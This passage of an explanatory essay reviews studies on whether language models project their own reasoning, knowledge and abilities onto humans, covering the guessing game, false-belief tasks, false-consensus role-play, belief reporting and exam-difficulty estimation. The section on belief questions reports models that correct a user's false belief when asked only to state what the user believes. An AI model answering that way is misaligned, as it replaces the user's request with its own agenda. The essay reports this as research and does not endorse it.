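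Whether Kim's models overestimate people depends on which people they play. A guess of 20 makes sense for a player who expects an average of about 30. An average of 30 is 7 points lower than that of Nagel's students, so the models would be assuming slightly too much reasoning against them. But it almost exactly matches the average of the first-year economists and is 11 points higher than that of the game theorists. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 university students who played each other in groups of three guessed 29 on average. Kim's prompt mentioned only "humans", so there is no single correct answer, and 30 is a reasonable estimate. The clearest overestimates came from GPT-4.1 nano and from GPT-4.1 mini, whose median guess of 12.5 implies that it expected ordinary people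 to play like game theorists.

If Nagel's students are the right comparison, the result fits anchoring and adjustment. A model could start from zero, where its own reasoning leads, raise its guess because people reason less, and stop at 20, slightly short of the best reply of about 24. But its guess could also come from what it has read about the game. In the study by Alekseenko and colleagues, Claude listed the steps from 50 down to 15 and mentioned research on where players tend to stop. In Kim's data, ten of the 21 models had a median guess between 21 and 22 against people, very close to the textbook answer of 22 for someone who expects others to take one step of reasoning.

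Kim's figures allow a rough check on these explanations. Twelve of the 21 models had a median guess of zero against other AI models, and the other nine guessed higher. If models anchored on how they expect an AI to play, we might expect the twelve to guess lower than the nine against people too. Their typical median against people was 21.4, compared with 20 for the nine. This is slight evidence against anchoring, but the models differ in many other ways, and some may know more about the human experiments than others.

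A better test would vary how long a model can reason. Epley and colleagues found that people under time pressure stay closer to their own view. Less time should lower a reasoning model's guess when playing against people if the model starts from zero and adjusts upwards, but raise it if the model starts from 50 and works down through the steps.

### Does the difference show self-awareness?

Kim interprets the results as evidence that advanced models are self-aware, in the sense that they represent their own reasoning and use that representation in the game. Kim doesn't claim that they are conscious. Kim counts a model as self-aware if it guesses significantly lower against AI than against people, and no higher against "AI models like you" than against AI models in general.

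People show a similar gap between human and AI opponents, so the gap alone isn't evidence that a player knows it is an AI. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment also played against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six explained that AI could reason its way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50.

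Some of this difference may come from practice, because the students always played against people first. In the three sessions where they had played other versions of the game before the relevant round against people, the gap between the averages shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Still, the students' explanations show that a common belief about AI is enough to make someone guess lower. A model could have learned the same belief from human writing.

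Kim recognises this problem and separates a general belief about AI from self-modelling. Only an additional drop when the opponents are "like you" would count as self-modelling. That drop was small, with the median guess averaging 1.15 points lower than against other AI models across the 21 models. Twelve models already had a median of zero against AI in general, so their medians couldn't fall any further, but they still met Kim's definition of self-awareness. The mean guesses differed more consistently and were lower against similar models for 20 of the 21. GPT-4.1's mean, for example, fell from 5.1 to 0.9.

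Even this extra drop doesn't require self-knowledge. Suppose a player is about to guess 20 and learns that everyone else reasons in the same way. The others must also be about to guess 20, so 13 would beat them. But they will have noticed this too, so the player has to go lower again, and the same reasoning repeats until the guess reaches zero. This works for any players who know they are alike, whether they are language models or identical twins. The player doesn't need to know anything else about itself, not even whether it is good at the game. A model doesn't even need to know beforehand that it is an AI, because the phrase "AI models like you" tells it so.

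A researcher could check this by describing the opponents as "people who reason exactly as you do." If models also guess zero against them, similarity explains the result. To test self-knowledge, the researcher could ask a model what a copy of itself would guess against people. The right answer is 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and about 22 for GPT-5. If each model predicted its own copies' guesses better than other models did, that would be evidence of self-knowledge. A model that answered "zero" on the assumption that AI is rational would be applying a stereotype that doesn't match its own guesses.

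### Remembered answers and unusual games

Another explanation for these results, from the economics of games, involves neither projection nor a belief about people. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve the solutions to famous games, which appear in textbooks, papers and exam answers, rather than working them out. If so, a model could have read both "about 22 against people" and "zero against perfect reasoners".

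Teo found some support for this in experiments with small open models, published as *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). In one game, four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People usually give about half at first and less in later rounds. Qwen 2.5 models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them, and did not lower them in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Teo infers that the models retrieve a way of playing that suits the type of game and then stick to it.

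These models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Teo cites a separate benchmark of 25 models, which did stop cooperating in the last round. So stronger models may respond more to the game they are playing.

To reduce the role of memory, a researcher could change the rules so that the familiar numbers no longer work. Suppose the target is 12 more than 60% of the average. Successive steps of reasoning then lead from 50 to 42, 37 and 34, and perfect reasoners choose 30. If a model predicts people's choices well in the two-thirds game but expects them to choose 30 here, its earlier success probably came from reading about that game. The researcher would need to test the new version on people first, in case they also find it unusually easy or hard.

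Games about cooperation could help in a different way, because models often don't make the choices that are rational in simple economic theory. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In one experiment that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. If a model like this assumes that people are rational, it should predict that they will hardly ever cooperate, whereas if it projects its own behaviour onto them, it should overestimate how often they do.

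A model might also predict too much cooperation because post-training taught it that people are nicer than they are. To test for projection, the researcher could train one copy of the model to betray its partner in games against other programs, without showing it any human players. If that copy comes to expect more betrayal from people too, the way it plays has affected its view of them.

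## Do models confuse what they know or think with what other people know or think?

People's actions depend on what they know as well as how they reason. Suppose a user shows a model a landlord's letter raising the rent by 12%, then asks it to write a message to a flatmate who hasn't seen the letter. If the message begins "I think we should refuse the 12%", the model may have treated its own knowledge as shared.

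### The false-belief test

Psychologists use the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, to study how children handle such differences. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The researcher asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Young children often say "the box", where they know the marble is.

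Researchers give models written versions of the same kind of story. The text includes the marble's real location, so the model has to set that fact aside when it predicts where Sally will look. If it does this only partly, its answers will lean towards the real location, as the curse of knowledge predicts.

When there are only two hiding places, a model can give the correct answer without tracking what Sally believes. The four-year-olds Saxe described assumed that anyone who doesn't know a fact will get it wrong. A model that followed this rule would also predict that Sally will look in the basket, because that is the only wrong place.

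### From stories to games

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the early results. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief stories, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate.

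GPT-3.5 seems to have made this mistake by following the usual plot of such stories. The mistake isn't the curse of knowledge, because a model that projected its own knowledge would have correctly answered "popcorn."

Even a model that passes a theory-of-mind test may not be doing anything specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-14B arrives at its answers. They found components that detect when a representation of the world differs from the world's current state. These components also play a part when the representation is an out-of-date photograph rather than a belief. The study leaves open whether the model also uses machinery specific to beliefs.

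Many researchers now test whether models can act on what others know. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models play a game in which objects move between containers while players enter and leave a room. At the end of each round, one player has to name what a container holds. The model can tell its teammate the answer and lose half a point, or pass and lose nothing. It should give the answer if the teammate missed a switch, and pass if the teammate's belief is still true.

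Among models that answered without writing out their reasoning, the better ones chose correctly in 64% of these rounds, where guessing would score 50%. Yet they answered the classic question about the teammate's false belief correctly 99.7% of the time. They also understood the rules, because they chose correctly 97% of the time when Ackerman listed what each player knew.

The models' typical mistake was to tell a teammate something the teammate already believed. The curse of knowledge would produce the opposite mistake, because a model that assumed its teammate knew what it knew would keep quiet when the teammate needed help.

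The models did even worse when they were the ones who had left the room. They should then have asked what had changed, but they chose correctly only 53% of the time. They accounted for what a teammate missed while outside, but failed to do the same for themselves. Assuming they were like the other players would have helped here. With written reasoning, some recent models matched the ten people who played the game.

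Other failures look more like projection. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had to choose the same word from a list without communicating. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the list might be "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If neither knows the other's job, both should choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either job. But usually at least one player chose a word linked to its own job. Most of the 14 models succeeded in 10% to 30% of these games when the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and almost never with simpler prompts.

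Rocca and colleagues call this egocentric projection. But the prompt has just given the model the role of a tailor, so a model that chooses "fabric" may only be playing that role. The researchers also haven't yet tested people, who might choose "fabric" too.

### A violin and four containers

In adults, the curse of knowledge is a matter of degree, so Susan Birch and Paul Bloom asked participants for probabilities in a 2007 study. In their story, Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it to another container, then rearranges all four so that a red one is where the blue one was. Some participants learned that the violin was now in the red container, and others learned only that it was in another container. Vicki believes the same thing in both versions, so any difference between the groups must come from what the participants know.

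On average, participants who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there first at 34%, compared with 23% for those who didn't know. They put the chance that she would look in the blue container first at 59%, while those who didn't know put it at 71%. Participants who knew that the violin was in the purple container, which stood somewhere Vicki had less reason to look, showed no significant bias.

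The true effect is probably smaller. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the study seven times and found a combined effect less than half as large. In their biggest experiment, with 917 participants, the average ratings for the red container were 22% and 17%. They also doubt that the task measures only egocentrism. In one experiment, people gave the red container a higher rating even when they knew the violin was in the purple one.

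*The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026), published in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, gave this task to three OpenAI models. It ran 1,350 trials with different names, colours and objects. GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge. It gave the blue container about 100% and the red one about 0%, regardless of what it was told about the violin and how much it reasoned.

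The two older models made more mistakes, but not the mistake people make. GPT-4o was more accurate when it knew where the violin was, giving the blue container about 77%, compared with 43% when it didn't know. GPT-4o mini gave the blue container between 12% and 35% and spread the rest over the others, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. It may have been projecting in an extreme way, by answering for the character entirely from its own information, or it may have misread the question.

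### Does a judge need a bias to predict it?

Yongsatianchot argues that a model free of human biases may mispredict people who have them. This problem arises when the model predicts the participants, or anyone else who judges what others know, such as a teacher who overestimates how much a new class has understood. The model may still predict the violinist correctly. Nobody in these studies measured where real people look for a violin that someone has moved, and GPT-5's 100% may be closer to the truth than the participants' 71%.

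Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how the average participant would answer. GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85% for the blue container, when the true averages ranged from 59% to 71%. Its own answer was 100%, so it had corrected for roughly half of the difference, which would fit anchoring and adjustment. GPT-4o gave lower answers itself, and its predictions for people were too low. The model that did better on the task also predicted that people would do better, as in the gambling experiments. But a weaker model may simply be worse at both answering the question and predicting people's answers.

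GPT-5 may have based its predictions on a remembered figure rather than on its own answer. Its reasoning included research findings in 46% to 62% of cases, depending on how much it reasoned. One such finding was that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container, though Yongsatianchot notes that these studies typically use two containers, not four. Only 15% to 21% of cases included the possibility that participants' knowledge might distort their judgement.

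The curse of knowledge explains less than half of the difference between GPT-5 and people. Participants who didn't know where the violin was had no such knowledge to project, yet they gave the blue container 29 points less than GPT-5 did. Knowing that it was in the red container lowered participants' answers by only another 12 points. A model that predicted the curse of knowledge perfectly but didn't account for people's general uncertainty would still be far from their actual answers.

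A model can also predict a human bias without having it, if it has the right information and uses it. Most people support climate action but underestimate how many others do. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to predict these underestimates in 125 countries. The models, particularly Claude, came within about 5 percentage points on average, although they did worse for poorer and less digitally connected countries. Their predictions also reflected people's tendency to judge others by themselves.

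### Has GPT-5 seen this story before?

GPT-5 may have done well because it recognised the test. Birch and Bloom published the task in 2007, and its plot is still recognisable when the names and colours are changed. A model could get every version right by choosing the container where the character left the object, without considering what she knows. Yongsatianchot found the same result for GPT-5 with pictures, but the pictures showed the same story.

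Ullman's method would help here. If the character watches the move through a window, she should go to the red container, but a model that relies on the plot will still output "blue". A researcher could also mention that her sister always hides things in the red container, so the character might guess where the violin is without seeing it moved.

Ackerman's results suggest that familiar stories aren't the whole explanation. Models answered the classic question almost perfectly even in scenarios designed to be unlike anything in the training data. But the question itself was familiar, and the same models did much worse when they had to choose an action. GPT-5's perfect score may therefore depend more on the familiar question than on the familiar story.

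### How many people would agree?

The role-play experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025) tests whether models project opinions, rather than knowledge, onto other people. The table gives the false consensus effect in percentage points. For example, GPT-4's "students" who had been assigned to sign the film release expected 60% of people to sign, and those assigned to refuse expected 52%, so the effect was 8 points.

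| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | People in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign the supermarket's film release | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Pay or contest a traffic fine | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Vote for or against space research | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

The average effect was about 8 points for GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, 14 for Claude and Mixtral, and 19 for people. People showed a similar effect in every story, whereas the models' results ranged from zero to 40 points. In the vote on space research, GPT-4's estimates of how many would agree with it averaged 60%, whichever side it was on. Claude did the same in the term-paper story. These answers look more like a stock response that a modest majority will agree than like estimates of public opinion.

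Small changes to the prompt changed the results substantially. In the supermarket story, adding an argument for the assigned choice raised GPT-4's effect from 8 to 20 points. Adding an argument against the choice reversed the effect in all four models. Claude's went from 25.5 to −29.5 points, so "students" who had signed now expected fewer people to sign than "students" who had refused. But adding irrelevant text also raised GPT-4's effect, to 19.5 points, and raised LLaMA 2's from 1 to 37.

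Reasoning usually reduced the effect. When the researchers told Claude to reason and then reconsider its reasoning, its effect in the supermarket story almost disappeared. The same instruction reduced GPT-4's effect in the space story from 20 points to 7.5, but tripled it in the supermarket story.

The estimates seem to depend heavily on whatever else is in the prompt. If the assigned choice were driving them, irrelevant text shouldn't change them this much, and an opposing argument should weaken the effect without reversing it. Because of this and the role-play, the study is weak evidence that models project opinions of their own. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

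### Can a common opinion pass for projection?

Letting models choose their opinions freely would avoid the role-play but create another problem, because the opinions they choose tend to be popular ones. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models echo the majority view and overestimate how common it is within a social group. Suppose that 60% of nurses favour longer shifts with more days off, and a model says it favours them too and estimates that 85% of nurses agree. This would look like projection even if the model only had an oversimplified picture of nurses, in which nearly everyone holds the majority view.

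Questions on which the model disagrees with most people would distinguish between the two explanations. If the model favours the longer shifts but only 30% of nurses do, projection should lead it to guess more than 30%, while an oversimplified picture should lead it to guess less, because it exaggerates the majority. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning both options in each story. An option's real popularity can't explain why the estimate changes with the assigned choice.

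The model may also have copied its estimate from people, who may expect more agreement than there is. To check this, researchers need to ask people both what they think and what they expect others to think, as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) did. Of the 22 participants who rated the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country," 19 agreed with it and 21 thought that other people would.

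### "Do I believe that?"

In conversation, a model often has to keep track of its user's beliefs, including false ones. In the Stanford interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains. If the user then asks what percentage they believe humans use, the model explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10%".

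Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones.

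The curse of knowledge doesn't easily explain why the model does better with Mary than with the user. The model has the same information in both cases, so if it couldn't set that information aside, it should fail with Mary too. It seems more likely that the model has learned to correct users but doesn't try to correct Mary because she isn't there.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found more evidence for this explanation. They asked ten open models questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the answer is always yes. The models got 25% of the questions about false beliefs right when their written reasoning checked whether X was true, and 76% when it didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". The models could therefore report what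 the user believed, but often answered whether the belief was true instead.

The wording of the belief also mattered. With "I seriously doubt that X", the models did about 14 points better when X was false than when it was true. The models would have doubted the false claim too, so checking the facts happened to lead them to the right answer.

For the user, the result can be much the same as projection, since the model's view replaces theirs, but the remedy is different. A developer can reduce the problem by adding one sentence to the prompt, though this might also discourage the model from correcting dangerous mistakes. Nguyen and Salim tested only single questions, so the sentence might not work as well in a long conversation.

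### What has the user not been told?

A model also has to notice what its user doesn't yet know. A doctor and a patient might both ask which signs show that a slow-growing lymphoma has become more aggressive. The doctor can use a dense answer about symptoms and scans, but the patient may first need to know what a lymphoma is.

*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated users. It represents a topic as a network of concepts, some of which depend on others, and updates a record of how well the user understands each one after every reply. A simulated user can't fully grasp a concept without understanding those it depends on, and learns less when a reply contains too much new material. The researchers checked the simulation against 705 sessions with real people. Where one model or teaching style clearly did better than another with real people, it also did better in the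 simulation 73% to 74% of the time.

In the simulation, DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was best for advanced users. The simulation doesn't show why they differed. A model that overwhelms a novice may assume that the novice knows what it knows. It may also have learned to give long answers, because post-training rewards answers that cover everything in one message, as Lee and colleagues point out. Asking the model to list what the novice already understands would help tell these explanations apart. If the list is accurate but the reply is still too dense, the model has judged the novice's knowledge correctly and failed to act on it.

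Explicit test questions miss this kind of failure because they make it clear that someone's knowledge matters. The user who wants a message to a flatmate doesn't ask what the flatmate knows about the rent. The model has to notice that this matters, work it out, and write the message accordingly.

A researcher could test this by changing only whether the flatmate has seen the landlord's letter, and counting how often the message mentions "the 12%" without explaining it. The researcher could then ask the model whether the flatmate knows about the increase. A model that correctly answers "no" after writing "we should refuse the 12%" would pass a false-belief test and still confuse the flatmate. People write such messages too, so the researcher should also give the letter to human writers. If they leave out the explanation as often, the model may have learned the habit from people.

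## Do models judge what people find hard by what they find hard themselves?

A model that passes false-belief tests may know what a pupil has been told and still misjudge how hard the pupil will find an exercise. Language models now solve most school exercises, so if they judge difficulty by their own experience, they should overestimate how well pupils will do. Exam results are a good way to test this because they show how many people answered each question correctly.

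### Ratings for four exams

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models how hard people would find the questions in four exams: the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Test-takers had already answered all the questions, and more than 300 medical students had answered each medical question.

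The researchers measured rank correlation. They ordered the questions from easiest to hardest by the test-takers' results and again by a model's ratings, then compared the two orders. The score is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The overall level of the ratings doesn't affect it. If 80%, 50% and 20% of students solve three questions, and a model predicts 99%, 98% and 97%, its rank correlation is 1, even though it greatly overestimates the students.

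| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | GPT-5's ratings | Difficulty worked out from models' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Across all four exams, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with real difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. GPT-5 was the best model on the medical exam, but on SAT maths it did better than only two old Llama 2 models.

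The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the test-takers' results, so their mistakes weren't random. The more advanced models also clustered most questions at the easy end of the scale. Projection could explain both findings, but so could a shared belief about difficulty that the models learned from similar text. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that human experts' difficulty ratings don't match test results well either, so the models may have copied human mistakes.

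### Do the ratings follow the models' own mistakes?

Li and colleagues call the problem a curse of knowledge, and point out that models easily solve many questions that people find hard. On the third of the medical exam questions that people found hardest, over 90% of the models could solve 70% of them. So the models have knowledge that could distort their ratings, but this doesn't show that it does.

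To look for a connection, the researchers had the models take the exams themselves and treated them as a class of 21 students. They used the Rasch model, a standard formula in exam research, which assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

For example, a student with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a question with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1, and a 12% chance if it is 3. Fitting this formula to the models' right and wrong answers shows how hard each question is for models.

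Li and colleagues say that the models' own mistakes match human difficulty even less well than their ratings do, but in their figures the two are almost equal, both averaging 0.28. The comparison is also uneven, because it combines the mistakes of 21 models but uses each model's ratings separately. When the researchers combined ratings too, the best 14 models reached 0.66 on SAT maths, compared with 0.39 for the models' own mistakes. Choosing those models for their accuracy inflates the result, but it still suggests that models' ratings reflect something about students that their mistakes don't.

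Li and colleagues also checked whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. They measured this with AUROC, which is the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen question it got wrong as harder than a randomly chosen question it got right. Ratings unrelated to the model's mistakes would score 0.5. The average was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest score, at 0.67.

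This is evidence against the simplest kind of projection, in which a model calls a question hard because it can't solve it. However, GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the SAT reading and writing questions correctly, so its ratings could be compared with only about 32 mistakes. If a model found nearly every question easy and projected this onto people, it would rate all the questions as easy. AUROC can't detect this because, like rank correlation, it ignores how high or low the ratings are overall. A model may also fail to predict which questions it would get wrong, in which case it could only project its expectation that it would get them right.

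### Newer models call nearly everything easy

In a follow-up study, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked at the level of the ratings by asking models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. Three of the researchers had worked on the earlier study, and the questions appear to be largely the same, so this isn't independent confirmation. The table shows how four models labelled questions that were hard for real students.

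| Model | Labelled "easy" | Labelled "medium" | Labelled "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

GPT-5 still ranked the questions by difficulty with some accuracy. Its rank correlation was 0.46, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.50 to 0.60. Its main error was rating everything too low.

More reasoning made this worse. When GPT-5 reasoned as little as possible, its agreement with the true labels was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its default reasoning setting, agreement fell to 0.20, while rank correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. The model may have solved each question as it reasoned and then judged it simple. Reasoning had a similar effect when GPT-4 Turbo predicted people's gambles. In contrast, Epley and colleagues' participants became less egocentric when they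 had more time.

When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5 three labelled questions of the same type, one from each difficulty level, its agreement only rose to 0.22. This suggests that the low agreement isn't just because GPT-5 uses the word "hard" differently from the exam's designers.

Models also underestimate the difficulty of questions in Brazil's national high school exam. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from 1 to 10. All ten rated them too low on average, OpenAI's o3 by about 3 points, GPT-4o by 1.8, and most of the others by about 1.

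Part of this error may come from the scale, because the researchers converted the exam's difficulty figures to 1–10 themselves, and their simplest prompt didn't explain what the numbers meant. But that can't explain why o3's ratings were so much lower than the other models'. Ability doesn't fully explain it either, since DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was off by only about 1 point.

Brant and colleagues also told four models which of seven countries the students came from, including Finland and the Dominican Republic. This changed the average ratings by only about 0.35 points, so the ratings depended little on who was taking the exam. We can't say how much they should have changed without results from students in all seven countries.

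### What if the model can see the answer?

The models in Li and colleagues' study saw the correct answer when they rated a question. Seeing the answer could make a question look easier to anyone. If someone tells you that "carthorse" is an anagram of "orchestra", it's hard to judge how long you would have taken to find it. This is also a curse of knowledge, but the knowledge comes from the prompt, so it could affect even a model that couldn't have solved the question.

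Brant and colleagues' prompts included the question, the answer options and descriptions of any pictures, but not the correct answer. Their models still underestimated difficulty, so seeing the answer can't fully explain the underestimates.

A researcher could measure the effect of seeing the answer by having the same model rate how hard questions are for students, with and without the answer. This would also test for projection. If hiding the answer raises the ratings mainly for questions the model can't solve, the model's own difficulty is influencing its judgement of students. If the ratings rise equally for all questions, the model's own difficulty probably isn't influencing them.

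### Can a strong model play a weak student?

One way to correct for a model's ability is to ask it to pretend to be less able. Li and colleagues told models to answer the exam questions as a weak student would, but this usually changed their scores by less than one percentage point. On SAT reading and writing, GPT-5 scored 97.8% as a weak student and 97.6% as itself. The researchers didn't tell the models what a weak student could do, because they wanted to see what the models would assume.

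In Wang and colleagues' study, playing a weak student raised GPT-5's agreement with the true labels from 0.14 to 0.43 and its rank correlation from 0.38 to 0.50. So GPT-5 may have information about struggling students that it doesn't normally use. But it had previously labelled almost everything easy, and using all three labels can improve rank correlation even if the model has no better information about students. Li and colleagues saw a similar gain when they averaged GPT-5's ratings over several roles, which they attribute to random errors cancelling out.

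Models seem to simulate students better when given more detailed instructions. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 maths questions from a US national test for grades 4, 8 and 12. When they asked models directly what percentage of students would solve each question, the estimates showed almost no correlation with the real figures. They then had each model play a class of 300 students at four skill levels, using the test's descriptions of what students at each level can do. The simulated students at higher levels did better, and the percentage of the class that solved each question correlated with the real percentage at up to 0.78. Combining three models raised this to 0.82 for grade 12.

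Models that were worse at maths often made better classes. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions itself and had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% and had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was also weaker than Qwen at 81%, reached only 0.42 to 0.44, perhaps because different questions were hard for it than for students.

This method deliberately uses projection by treating a model's failures as evidence about students' failures, which works if the two are alike. The match was weaker for specific wrong answers. The simulated class's most common wrong answer was the same as the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions. On a question with three wrong options, guessing would match 33% of the time.

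Simulated students can also be too similar to each other. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that if nearly all of them solve the easy questions, their results can't show which of those questions are harder.

### Judging other people's medical exams

The difficulty of medical exam questions is especially hard to predict. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) explains that question writers follow rules that remove padding and accidental hints, so the wording reveals little about difficulty. In a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of US medical licensing questions, the best system reached a rank correlation of only 0.25. Poor predictions on these exams may therefore come from a lack of information.

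Xiong and colleagues tested newer models on the same questions and on an exam for physician assistants, whose difficulty figures weren't public. They asked the models for a percentile and told them that the questions were spread evenly across the scale, which discourages a model from calling them all easy. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.44 on the first exam and 0.49 on the second. Its 0.44 is higher than GPT-5's 0.36 in the earlier study, although the prompts differed and Claude rated only 201 of the 667 questions. So a more capable model isn't necessarily worse at ranking questions.

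Six open models judged difficulty in two ways, by rating single questions and by choosing the harder of two. Gemma 4 31B was the best at both. Its ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.35 and 0.41 on the two exams. When it compared each question with about 40 others, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.44.

Gemma also took the exams itself. The probability it gave to the correct answer was a weaker guide to human difficulty than its judgements were, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.31. Its judgements must therefore have drawn on something besides its own confidence. This doesn't rule out some projection, which a researcher could look for by putting both measures into the regression formula. The model was also given the correct answers when it judged the questions, but not when it took the exams.

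### How long would an expert need?

For longer tasks, researchers often measure difficulty by how long a person takes. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes a human expert would need for various computing tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the time. If they had projected their own speed, they would have underestimated it. However, the estimates were compared with the times of the first people to solve each challenge. A typical expert would need longer, so the estimates may be more accurate than this comparison suggests.

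The models made a different mistake on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people had sorted by length into four groups, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. Their estimates were too close together to separate the longer tasks properly. The prompts included example tasks with times, which may have influenced the estimates.

*BRIDGE* also shows that a model could project its own difficulties onto people and still be right. The researchers used an extended version of the Rasch model to estimate how hard 170 tasks were for AI. This difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in how long people needed, on a logarithmic scale, and people needed about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. The link is much stronger than for exam questions, probably in part because these tasks ranged from single steps to long engineering projects.

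Models do at least give different time estimates for people and for themselves. *AgentTime* (2026) asked models how long the same task would take them or a skilled human. Anthropic's Fable 5 typically estimated that a person would need about four times as long as it would, and OpenAI's Sol about three times. In one case, a model estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, which is about two years of full-time work. The models sometimes named the person who had first completed the task, so they may have based some estimates on history. Models can be badly wrong about their own speed, as Garikaparthi found, but these two don't seem to assume that people work at their speed.

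### Reading time and memory

Students may get an exam question wrong because they don't understand it, forget the beginning of a long passage, lose concentration or run out of time, and exam results combine all these reasons. Acquaye and colleagues mention simulations that give artificial students a limited memory. Because researchers supply the limit, these simulations don't test whether a model would allow for it without being told.

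A researcher could test this by changing only the length of a passage. Suppose pupils have 15 minutes to read 1,200 words and answer ten questions. At 200 words a minute, reading takes six minutes and leaves 54 seconds for each question. If the researcher adds 1,200 irrelevant words, the pupils have 18 seconds for each question. If a model's predicted scores are nearly the same for both versions, the predictions don't account for reading time, even if the model can correctly calculate that the longer passage takes 12 minutes to read.

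### What happens in a lesson

A 13-year-old might ask an AI tutor for an easy question to start a lesson on percentages. The tutor might ask what a jacket cost before a 20% discount brought its price down to £60. It might consider this easy because the solution takes one step: £60 is 80% of the old price, so the old price was £60 ÷ 0.8 = £75.

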